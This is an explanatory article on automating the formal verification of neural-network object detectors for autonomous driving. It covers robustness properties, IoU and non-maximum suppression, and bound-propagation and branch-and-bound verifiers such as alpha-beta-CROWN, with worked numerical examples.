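# Automating the formal verification of neural-network object detectors for autonomous driving

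## What does it mean to verify an object detector?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian", a rectangle (the bounding box) that marks where the object is, and a confidence score. Driver-assistance and self-driving systems use detectors to find other road users and traffic signs in camera images. The core of a modern detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers adjust these parameters using many example images until the output is mostly right, instead of writing rules for recognising a car.

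Object detectors are usually judged by running them on images in which people have already marked the objects, and counting the errors. Formal verification instead seeks a mathematical proof that the detector's output stays correct for every input in a defined set, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a barely visible change to each pixel. Researchers want such proofs largely because very small changes to an image can make a neural network miss objects. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard detector scored 78.7 out of 100 on a common accuracy measure when run on KITTI, a collection of road images. The score was 35.1 after an attack program searched for small changes to the images that would cause errors.

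A proof of this kind requires someone to put the network into a suitable form, state the property precisely and interpret the result. Automating verification means having software do as much of this work as possible, so that the proofs can be rerun whenever the detector changes.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of detectors dating from 2016. Suppose a front camera records a road with one car on it, and software scales the image to 640 by 640 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives about 1.2 million numbers.

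The network treats the image as a grid and predicts a fixed number of boxes for each cell. In the original design, the output consists of S × S × (B × 5 + C) numbers, where S is the number of cells along each side, B the number of boxes per cell and C the number of object classes (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The five numbers per box give its position, size and confidence score. Other versions give each box its own class probabilities, as in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which describes each candidate by its centre, width, height, confidence and one probability per class, the highest of which determines the label. The number of candidates depends only on the size of the input, so an empty road produces as many as a traffic jam. A full-size detector produces thousands of candidates, and nearly all of them are useless.

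Reducing them to a short list requires a measure of how well two boxes agree, usually intersection over union (IoU). This is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical boxes). Suppose the car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and candidate A is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 square pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so their IoU is about 0.67. Candidate B, the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right, shares 3,600 square pixels with the true box out of 8,400 covered, for an IoU of about 0.43. According to *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers typically count two boxes as marking the same object when their IoU is at least 0.5, so A would count as detecting the car and B would not.

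The detector itself does not know the true box, of course, and has to choose between A and B by other means. This is the task of non-maximum suppression (NMS), which usually works through the candidates in order of confidence. As *FeatureNMS* (2020) describes the classical procedure, it takes the most confident remaining box, compares it with the boxes that it has already kept, and discards it if the overlap with any of them is too large. Liu and colleagues express the outcome as three rules, with thresholds that are common in practice:

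1. A box can be in the final list only if its confidence is at least 0.25.
2. If a box reaches that confidence and is still missing from the final list, then the list contains a box of the same class, at least as confident, whose IoU with the missing box is 0.45 or more.
3. No two boxes of the same class in the final list have an IoU of 0.45 or more with each other.

Suppose A has confidence 0.80 and B has 0.78. Their IoU with each other is 0.67, so only the more confident one, A, stays. The final list has one entry, a car at A's coordinates with confidence 0.80.

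The neural network and the post-processing are often separate pieces of software. In *Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (2026), a study of detectors on small AI chips, the common output of the YOLOv5m network is what its three detection heads produce, and box decoding, confidence filtering and NMS run afterwards. Some newer designs don't use NMS, such as the YOLO version described in *YOLO26* (2025), whose network directly outputs a list of detections without duplicates.

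### Queries and verdicts

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a neural network. The property always has the same form: for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it as

for all x in C: h(x) > 0

where C is the set of inputs and h(x) is a number, computed from the network's output, that is positive only if the output is acceptable. In most studies C is a perturbation set around one image: it contains every image in which each pixel value lies within a distance ε of the original value. If the condition holds throughout the set, the network has local robustness at that image. Liu and colleagues use an ε of 1/255 or 2/255, which is one or two steps on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. For the road image above, the condition could be that the final list still contains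 a box with the label "car" and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. An input that breaks this condition causes a misdetection.

In the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which compares verifiers on common problems, each query also has a time limit. The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Safe" means that it has proved the property. "Unsafe" means that the condition fails for at least one image in the set, called a counterexample. "Unknown" means that the verifier has established neither. Many verifiers calculate outer limits on what the network can output over the whole set (bound propagation), and *FAME* (2026) points out that these limits may be too loose to prove a true property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which compares verifiers for program code, also reports queries that ended without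 a result because the tool ran out of time or memory or did not support a mathematical function.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "safe" or "unsafe". Neither property is much use alone, since a program that answers every query with "unknown" is sound and one that answers every query with "safe" is complete. For safety purposes, unsoundness is the more serious failing, because an unsound verifier can report that a false property holds, while an incomplete one only leaves some queries undecided. The competition's scoring reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown verdict earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

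Even when a sound verifier returns "safe", the result covers only one neighbourhood, meaning an image and its slight variations. Proofs for a hundred road images therefore do not establish how the detector behaves on other road scenes. A verifier cannot cover all images that contain a pedestrian, because no mathematical description of that set exists. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) accordingly notes that only local robustness can be verified for object detectors based on deep learning.

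### Why a passed test or a failed attack is not a proof

Testing many altered images is not enough to verify a detector, because there are far too many possible images to test them all. If each of the 1.2 million colour values in the road image can stay as it is or move one step up or down, the number of possible images has roughly 586,000 digits. A million random trials can support a statistical claim about how rare failures are, but they cannot rule out a failure.

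An adversarial attack searches for failures more efficiently than random sampling because it follows the network's gradients towards inputs that make the output worse. A counterexample proves the property false, so some verifiers begin with an attack and attempt a proof, which takes more computation, only if the attack fails. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, used a verifier that first runs an attack, then tries a quick but incomplete proof method, and then a complete one.

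An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that the property holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a search that reports the property as true whenever it finds no counterexample is complete but not sound. Zhou and colleagues provide evidence that attacks can miss counterexamples that exist. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points close to correctly classified inputs, then attacked the networks with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second collection of attacks. They kept only the counterexamples that all of these attacks missed, and 206 remained. The inputs had between 10 and 75 values, whereas a camera image has more than a million. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs with the correct answer, in perturbation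 sets that extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction.

The experiment shows that a very thorough attack can miss a counterexample even in a very small network. Zhou and colleagues built these networks so that their errors would be hard to find, so the experiment doesn't measure how often attacks miss counterexamples in an ordinary detector.

### Why detectors are harder than classifiers

Most research on verification concerns image classifiers, which assign a single label to a whole image. A robustness query for a classifier with ten classes consists of nine comparisons, because the score of the correct class must exceed each of the other nine. A verifier can prove these one at a time.

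A detector has many more outputs, and the condition on them has a more awkward logical form. Some box must find the car in every image in the set, but it can be a different box for each image. A counterexample is an image on which every box fails. Suppose box A fails on some of the altered images and box B on others, but never both on the same one. The property is true, but a verifier that examines each box separately cannot prove it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a reduced benchmark based on YOLOv2, with images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Its network still outputs 5 boxes for each of 13 × 13 cells, which makes 845 boxes and 21,125 numbers.

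Box geometry adds to the difficulty because the IoU depends on all four coordinates of the predicted box at once and does not simply rise or fall with any of them. Widening a box that is too narrow, for example, raises the IoU up to a point and then lowers it. In *VerifIoU*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) identify this behavior and the function being neither convex nor concave as main obstacles, and they develop a method specifically for bounding it.

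A result that holds for the network alone can also fail once post-processing is included. In the example above, A had confidence 0.80 and B had 0.78. Suppose a slight change to the image swaps the two scores without moving either box. NMS now keeps B and discards A, and the detector misses the car because B's IoU with the true box is only 0.43. A property that refers only to the network's raw output would still hold, because that output still includes a good box. The VNN-COMP benchmark uses a property of this type. Elboher and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only images with one object and one predicted box. Liu and colleagues include NMS, but their guarantee for the complete detector is statistical.

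Finally, verifying a detector on large images can take a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes for a YOLO network with 640 by 640 inputs. The 52 by 52 pixel benchmark image has about 1/150 as many input values. Lébé and colleagues conclude from existing work that formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detectors and datasets.

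### The steps of an automated pipeline

An automated process has to take a trained detector through the following steps. Software can do most of each step, but a person still has to make some decisions.

1. Export the network to a file that the verifier can read. An engineer still decides how much of the post-processing to include, and rewrites operations that the verifier does not support. Elboher and colleagues, for example, had to express the IoU condition without division.
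2. Choose images and perturbation sets. A script can draw the images, as Liu and colleagues did when they took 100 at random from a public dataset, but somebody has to judge which road scenes matter and how much change the detector should withstand.
3. Generate the properties. Software can fill in a template with the label and true box of each object. People draw or check those boxes and set the thresholds, and this can be a difficult engineering question: Cohen and colleagues, who worked on runway detection for aircraft, left open at what distance a detection should be stable and with what IoU.
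4. Run the verifier on every query. VNN-COMP requires scripts that install and start each tool without help, so the manual part is mainly the choice of tool, settings and time limits. The competition allows six hours per benchmark, enough for 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each.
5. Check the verdicts. A program can feed each counterexample back through the network to confirm that the condition really fails, as the competition's organisers do. An engineer looks into the unknown verdicts and considers whether a counterexample resembles anything a camera might record. For a "safe" verdict there is no equally simple check.
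6. Store the verdicts with the versions of the network, the properties and the verifier, and repeat the process after each change to the detector. If a property held last month and fails now, a person decides whether the new detector can go into the vehicle.

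## How does a verifier prove something about every input at once?

To prove that h(x) > 0 for all x in C, a verifier only needs a lower bound on h over C that is above zero. If the calculated bound is 0.2, the property holds, even if the true minimum is 0.7. If the calculated bound is −0.3, the property may be true or false, because the true minimum could be on either side of zero.

Most operations in a neural network are easy to bound. A typical network alternates between layers that compute weighted sums, such as convolutions, and layers that apply an activation function to each sum. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A weighted sum and its ReLU together form a unit. In a ReLU network, the difficulty of bounding the output comes entirely from the kink at zero, where the slope of ReLU changes from 0 to 1.

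A network with one input and two units is enough to compare the main methods:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

This function is the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is at most 1.5.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method computes a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and half-width r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new values are

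μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the same weights without their minus signs. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation adds these ranges and bounds the sum between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, it cannot prove the property. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 in one unit and −1 in the other, but the intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x.

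This loss of information repeats at every layer, and Gowal and colleagues note that the limits are often loose for arbitrary networks. But when they included the interval limits in the training objective, the networks adapted so that the limits became tight. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this reduced the share of test images without a robustness proof from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%, for pixel changes of up to 8/255. The method requires retraining, so it doesn't help with a detector whose parameters are already fixed.

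### Linear bound propagation

CROWN, a method introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, preserves more of the dependence on the input. It bounds the output by linear functions of the input instead of by fixed numbers. Because ReLU is not linear, the method encloses it between two straight lines. If the input z of a unit lies between l and u, there are three cases:

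- If u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z.
- If l < 0 < u, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The first two cases involve no approximation. In the third, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through the kink.

The calculation then runs backwards from the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain it roughly as follows:

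1. Write h as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. For a lower limit on h, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Substitute the weighted sums that feed these units. This gives a limit on h in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the input is left, so that h(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in C.
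5. Find the smallest value of this linear function. If C contains all images within ε of an image x₀, the smallest value is a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

The verifier also needs l and u for every hidden unit. It can find them by treating each unit as an output and applying the same procedure to the part of the network before it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the computation for m layers of n units each grows in proportion to m²n³. They could compute bounds for a network with more than 10,000 units in about one minute on a single processor core.

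In the example, l = −1 and u = 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel, which is enough for linear bound propagation to prove that y is at most 1.5.

The choice of α didn't matter here because the calculation used only upper lines. It does matter for a second small network:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

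This output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 and then stays there. Suppose the verifier has to prove that y is at most 0.6. The second unit is subtracted, so an upper limit on y needs that unit's lower line, which gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5). Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve. Here l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so α is 0 and the upper limit is 1. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the limit falls to 0.75.

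The optimised form of CROWN, usually written α-CROWN, searches for good values of α. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust all the values together by following gradients, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the search can stop at any time without making the proof unsound. In the second network, however, no value of α gives a limit below 0.75, so a single pass of linear bounds cannot prove the property even though it is true.

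### Unstable units and branch and bound

A unit is stable if its input stays on one side of zero over the whole perturbation set. The verifier can treat it exactly because it is either always active (ReLU(z) = z) or always inactive (ReLU(z) = 0). Only unstable units, which can be active for some images in the set and inactive for others, need the two-line approximation. For an input range from l to u, the upper line at z = 0 is −ul/(u − l) above the true value. This gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1 and 0.05 for a range from −0.1 to 0.1. Increasing ε widens the ranges, so more units become unstable and each one adds a larger error. Errors in early layers also widen the ranges in later layers.

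Branch and bound reduces these errors by dividing the query into cases:

1. Calculate a limit for the whole perturbation set. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable unit and create two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The unit is stable in each case.
3. Calculate new limits for both cases and discard any case for which they prove the property.
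4. Split the remaining cases again. The verdict is "safe" when none are left and "unsafe" if a counterexample turns up.

For the second network, the verifier can split the first unit at x = 0. When x is negative, both units are inactive and y = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit is active and the input of the second lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Setting α = 1 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The property holds because y is below 0.6 in both cases, even though the second unit is still unstable when x is between 0 and 1.

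Splitting also works for the first network. If x ≥ 0 then y = x, and if x < 0 then y = −x, so even plain intervals give an upper limit of 1 in both cases, which proves that y is at most 1.5.

| Method | Limit for the first network (to prove: at most 1.5) | Limit for the second network (to prove: at most 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2, not proved | 1, not proved |
| Linear bounds, α set by rule | 1, proved | 1, not proved |
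| Linear bounds, α optimised | 1, proved | 0.75, not proved |
| One split at x = 0, then linear bounds | 1, proved | 0.5, proved |

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs, as Li and colleagues do for control systems, which often have only a few inputs. Splitting ranges is much less practical for images. Halving the ranges of 30 colour values creates more than a billion cases, and the road image from the previous section has about 1.2 million values. Xu and colleagues therefore split units instead.

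However, splitting a hidden unit adds a condition on a value inside the network, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a multiplier β for each split. Suppose that inputs p and q both lie between −1 and 1, that a split adds the condition p − q ≥ 0, and that the verifier needs a lower limit on 2p − q. Without the condition, the limit is −3. With it, p − q is never negative, so subtracting it cannot increase the result: 2p − q ≥ (2p − q) − (p − q) = p ≥ −1. This calculation uses β = 1, but any β of zero or more gives a valid limit, and the method optimises β together with α.

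The multipliers also help the verifier recognise combinations of splits that no input can satisfy. Xu and colleagues point out that branch and bound can be incomplete if it does not check for these combinations. They checked for them where necessary using linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear function under linear constraints.

The order of the splits affects how many cases the verifier must check. One common rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the limit. Wang and colleagues also use a more careful rule that calculates the actual limits for the best few candidates before choosing one.

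Dividing the perturbation set into cases also helps verify a detector's requirement that some box must find the car. Li and colleagues explain that when a property requires at least one of several conditions to hold, each case needs a proof of only one of them. Box A can therefore satisfy the requirement in one part of the set and box B in another.

### Why the worst case takes exponential time

A network with n unstable units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. The network is linear within each combination, so checking one is easy. Checking them all is difficult because 30 unstable units can produce more than one billion combinations.

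Branch and bound usually avoids most of these combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast, and that a fast algorithm for one of them would solve them all. (Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists.)

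One side of this result is simple: given a counterexample, a computer can quickly run the network and confirm it. The other side is that ReLU units can represent logic puzzles. Take the problem of choosing true or false for a list of variables so that every clause in a formula, such as "A or B or not C", is true. This is a classic NP-complete problem, and a network can represent it as follows:

- Each variable is an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. "Not C" is 1 − C.
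- The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + 1 − C)) represents the clause. It never exceeds 1, and at inputs of 0 or 1 it equals 1 only if the clause is true.
- The expression A − 2·ReLU(A − 0.5) is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it can serve as a penalty for values that are neither true nor false.

Let the output be the sum of all clause values minus all penalties. With k clauses, the output can reach k only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below k could therefore also decide quickly whether any such formula can be satisfied.

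Some detector queries may therefore run out of time however good the software is. In the worst case, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more unstable units in the same time. But the result does not show that any particular road image leads to a hard query. If most units are stable or the property holds by a wide margin, the verifier may need few splits or none.

### The cascade in alpha-beta-CROWN

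The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines these methods and tries the cheaper ones first. Li and colleagues describe three stages:

1. **Attack.** The verifier starts from many points in the perturbation set and follows gradients towards a violation, moving each point back into the set whenever it leaves. If it finds a counterexample, the verdict is "unsafe" and the process ends.
2. **Incomplete bounds.** If the attack fails, the verifier calculates linear bounds without any splitting. If these prove the property, the verdict is "safe". Otherwise, the next stage reuses them as a starting point.
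3. **Branch and bound.** The verifier splits the undecided query repeatedly and calculates bounds for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). It also continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller cases. If the time limit expires first, the verdict is "unknown".

All three stages can run without intervention, and an engineer can adjust each one through settings. According to MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for a MATLAB interface to the verifier, the default attack makes 64 random starts of 100 steps each, and the optimisation of α also takes 100 steps by default. An example on the same page checks 20 images of handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel and leaves out branch and bound. The two remaining stages, which need less computation, settled 17 of the 20 queries, with 4 proofs and 13 counterexamples, and left 3 undecided.

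The later stages can also find counterexamples that the attack misses. Gowal and colleagues give an example in which an attack with 10 random starts of 200 steps each failed on an image of an eight, but an exhaustive search found an image in the same perturbation set that the network classified as a two.

### Smooth activations, max-pooling and attention

Many networks contain operations other than weighted sums and ReLU. Linear bound propagation can handle any operation that the verifier can enclose between linear functions, but the approximation may be worse and branch and bound is more complicated.

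The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth activation function that curves upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Where it curves downwards, a straight line joining the curve's values at the two ends of the range lies below it and a tangent lies above it, while the line lies above and the tangent below where it curves upwards. If the range includes zero, the verifier uses suitable tangents for both the upper and lower bounds. Zhang and colleagues found that bounding networks with smooth activations took only about 20% more computation than bounding ReLU networks.

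Splitting is a bigger problem, because one split doesn't make a smooth unit linear. Each further split narrows the range and improves the approximation, but some error remains, so the verifier can't reduce a smooth network to a finite list of linear cases. *GenBaB*, the method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extends branch and bound to smooth functions and is now part of alpha-beta-CROWN.

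Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window of an image. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) expresses it with ReLU as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. A window of four values requires three such steps, each of which adds one ReLU unit. A unit is unstable whenever the verifier cannot determine which of the two values being compared is larger.

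Attention, the central operation of Transformer networks, compares different parts of an image and combines them using weights that depend on the image itself. The network therefore multiplies quantities that both vary over the perturbation set, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies by fixed weights. For a product pq, one valid upper limit is

pq ≤ l_q·p + u_p·q − u_p·l_q

where l and u again mark the ends of each range. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, this gives pq ≤ −p + q + 1. At p = q = 0 the limit is 1 although the true product is 0. Attention also uses softmax, which involves exponentials and a division, and each of these adds further error. The IoU formula combines products and a division as well, which is one reason why it needs special treatment.

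### Earlier methods: SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Before fast linear bounds became common, researchers often gave verification problems to general-purpose solvers. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) search through logical choices, such as which units are active, and check whether each set of choices is consistent with the network's arithmetic. Reluplex adapted this approach to ReLU networks, and Marabou is a later verifier in the same family. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with only 300 units.

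Mixed-integer solvers instead represent each unstable unit with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input and v its output, the conditions are

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ, and v ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The unit is active with v = z when δ = 1, and inactive with v = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two conditions combine into v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that CROWN uses. The solver then branches on δ wherever this approximation is too loose. As in branch and bound, stable units need no δ. Gowal and colleagues identify the number of δ variables as the critical bottleneck.

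In practice, the programs differ mainly in how they calculate bounds for each case. Mixed-integer solvers, like earlier branch-and-bound verifiers, typically solve a linear program, which is hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Bound propagation suits GPUs well because it consists mostly of the same matrix operations as running a network. On a common set of CIFAR-10 queries, Wang and colleagues found that verification with bound propagation was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

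The older methods remain useful for small networks. In *ModelVerification.jl*, Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers on 45 queries for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou took 13.6 seconds on average and alpha-beta-CROWN took 8.4 seconds. The two approaches also overlap. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with α-CROWN supplying tight ranges for the hidden units.

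## How can "the object is still detected" be checked mathematically?

For a classifier, the number h(x) that a verifier must prove positive is the difference between two scores. Defining h(x) for a detector is harder because it requires first specifying which lists of boxes are correct for an image, then expressing the overlap between boxes in operations that the verifier can bound.

### Three kinds of failure

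Elboher and colleagues define three failures. Suppose that an image contains m objects, G₁ to Gₘ, each with a true box and a class, and that the detector returns n boxes, D₁ to Dₙ, each with a class. The threshold τ is the smallest acceptable IoU, usually 0.5. A misdetection occurs if

m > n, or there is an object Gᵢ such that IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ for every box Dⱼ

In plain words, the list is shorter than the number of objects, or some object has no box close enough to it. To rule this out, the verifier has to prove the opposite for every image in the perturbation set:

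m ≤ n, and for every object Gᵢ there is a box Dⱼ with IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) > τ

Classes do not appear in this formula, so a box with the label "truck" is good enough for a car if it is in the right place. Misclassification takes the label into account:

m > n, or there is an object Gᵢ such that, for every box Dⱼ, IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) < τ or the classes of Gᵢ and Dⱼ differ

A misclassification occurs when some object has no box with both the right position and the right label. Every misdetection is therefore also a misclassification, so a proof that rules out misclassification also rules out misdetection.

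Overdetection is the reverse problem, in which the detector reports something that is not there:

n > m, or there is a box Dⱼ such that, for every object Gᵢ, IoU(Dⱼ, Gᵢ) < τ or the classes of Gᵢ and Dⱼ differ

Here the list is longer than the number of objects, or one of its boxes matches no real object.

A proof against misdetection alone doesn't guarantee that each object has its own box, because the formula lets one box count for two objects. For example, one parked car may partly hide another, with true boxes that are both 100 pixels wide, equally high and offset horizontally by 20 pixels. A box halfway between them has an IoU of 90/110, or about 0.82, with each. If the detector returns only this box, the condition m ≤ n fails. If it also returns a box on the empty pavement, the condition holds and both cars have a match, although they share the same box. The overdetection formula catches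 this case because the box on the pavement matches nothing.

The formulas refer to the final list of boxes, whose length can vary between images in a perturbation set. Elboher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by setting m = n = 1. The property for misdetection is then IoU > τ, and the property for misclassification is IoU > τ with the correct label. They treat overdetection as identical to misdetection here, but their formula for overdetection includes the label, which makes it identical to misclassification instead. Misdetection and misclassification are the same only if the dataset has a single class.

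### Expressing the IoU as extra network layers

The network outputs the coordinates of a box but not its IoU with the true box. Elboher and colleagues therefore add layers behind the original output that calculate what the property needs. Let (x_g, y_g) be the top-left corner of the true box, w_g its width and h_g its height, and let x_d, y_d, w_d and h_d be the same values for the predicted box. The added layers work as follows:

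1. Find the edges of the overlap. Its left edge is max(x_g, x_d) and its right edge is min(x_g + w_g, x_d + w_d). The top and bottom edges follow in the same way from y and h.
2. Calculate the width w_I and height h_I of the overlap by subtracting these edges, and replace negative results with zero, since the boxes do not overlap in that case.
3. Calculate the area of the overlap, A_I = w_I · h_I, and the area of the predicted box, A_d = w_d · h_d.
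4. Calculate the area of the union, A_U = A_g + A_d − A_I, where A_g is the known area of the true box.

The IoU is A_I/A_U, but most verifiers do not support division by a quantity that depends on the image. Multiplying both sides of the condition by A_U removes the division:

A_I/A_U > τ is equivalent to A_I > τ · A_U, and therefore to A_I − τ · A_U > 0

The last added layer outputs z = A_I − τ · A_U, and the verifier has to prove that z is positive. In the road example from the first section, candidate A and the true box overlap by 4,800 square pixels (A_I) and together cover 7,200 (A_U). At τ = 0.5, z = 4,800 − 3,600 = 1,200, so A is acceptable. For candidate B, z = 3,600 − 4,200 = −600, so B is not acceptable.

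The multiplication by A_U is valid only if A_U is positive. A_U is positive for every real box, but a network can output a negative width. Suppose the true box has an area of 100 and the network predicts a width of −11 and a height of 10. Then A_d = −110, A_I = 0 and A_U = −10, so z = 5 at τ = 0.5, and the verifier would accept a box that does not exist. Nothing in the formulas prevents this, so an implementation has to keep widths and heights from being negative, for example with a ReLU.

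### Are all the multipliers really known in advance?

Elboher and colleagues state that their encoding needs only subtraction and multiplication by numbers known in advance, so that ordinary network layers can represent it. This is correct for the final step. Inserting the formula for the union gives

z = (1 + τ) · A_I − τ · A_d − τ · A_g

which is a weighted sum of areas with fixed weights. The maximum and minimum operations are no problem either, because ReLUs can express them, as in max-pooling.

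The claim does not hold for the areas themselves. A_I is the product of w_I and h_I, and A_d is the product of w_d and h_d. All four factors depend on the predicted box and therefore on the image. Only A_g is constant. A square box with side s has area s², which is a curved function of s, but a network of weighted sums and ReLUs can produce only functions made of straight pieces. The condition z > 0 is therefore linear in the areas but quadratic in the coordinates of the box.

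The encoding still works, because alpha-beta-CROWN can bound such products above and below by linear functions, as it does for attention. But these bounds remain inexact even after branch and bound has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive. Elboher and colleagues prove completeness under the assumption that the underlying verifier is complete. On a network with these products, the verifier can be complete only if it also splits the ranges of the multiplied quantities.

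### Calculating the IoU from the ranges of four edges

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *VerifIoU*, bounds the IoU outside the network. Ordinary bound propagation first calculates a range for each of the four edges of the predicted box over the whole perturbation set. A separate function then calculates a lower limit on the IoU from these ranges. If this limit is at least τ, the property holds.

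They compare two versions of this function. The plain version follows the IoU formula one operation at a time and calculates a range for each intermediate result. The optimal version finds the smallest and largest IoU that any box within the four ranges can have.

Take a true box of 10 by 10, and suppose that the network predicts exactly this box for the original image. Over the perturbation set, each edge can move by up to 1 in either direction. The left and bottom edges then lie between −1 and 1, and the right and top edges between 9 and 11. The plain version calculates:

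- The predicted box is between 8 and 12 wide and between 8 and 12 high, so its area is between 64 and 144.
- The overlap is between 8 and 10 wide and between 8 and 10 high, so its area is between 64 and 100.
- The union is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180 and at least 100 + 64 − 100 = 64.
- The IoU is at least 64/180, or about 0.36, and at most 100/64, or about 1.56.

The upper limit is useless because no IoU exceeds 1. The lower limit is below 0.5, so at τ = 0.5 the verdict is "unknown".

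The limit of 0.36 combines numbers from different boxes, because the overlap is 64 only if all four edges move inwards, and the area of the predicted box is 144 only if they all move outwards. The union is never larger than 144 in this example, but even with that value the limit would be 64/144, or about 0.44, and the property would remain unproved. *COMMIT* (2024), which deals with systems that combine several sensors, calculates this kind of limit for three-dimensional boxes by dividing the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union.

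The optimal version relies on a simple fact about the IoU. When one edge of the predicted box moves towards the corresponding edge of the true box, the IoU rises or stays the same, whatever the other three edges do. When the edge moves away, the IoU falls or stays the same. The lowest IoU therefore occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves only 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. In the example, these include:

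| Movement of the edges | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inwards (8 by 8) | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| All outwards (12 by 12) | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |
| Whole box shifted diagonally | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| Narrower and taller (8 by 12) | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |

The minimum over all 16 is 0.64, so the property holds at τ = 0.5. To find the largest IoU, the function sets each edge to its true position if the range contains it, and otherwise to the nearest end of the range. If the ranges are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, the lower limit is 0.

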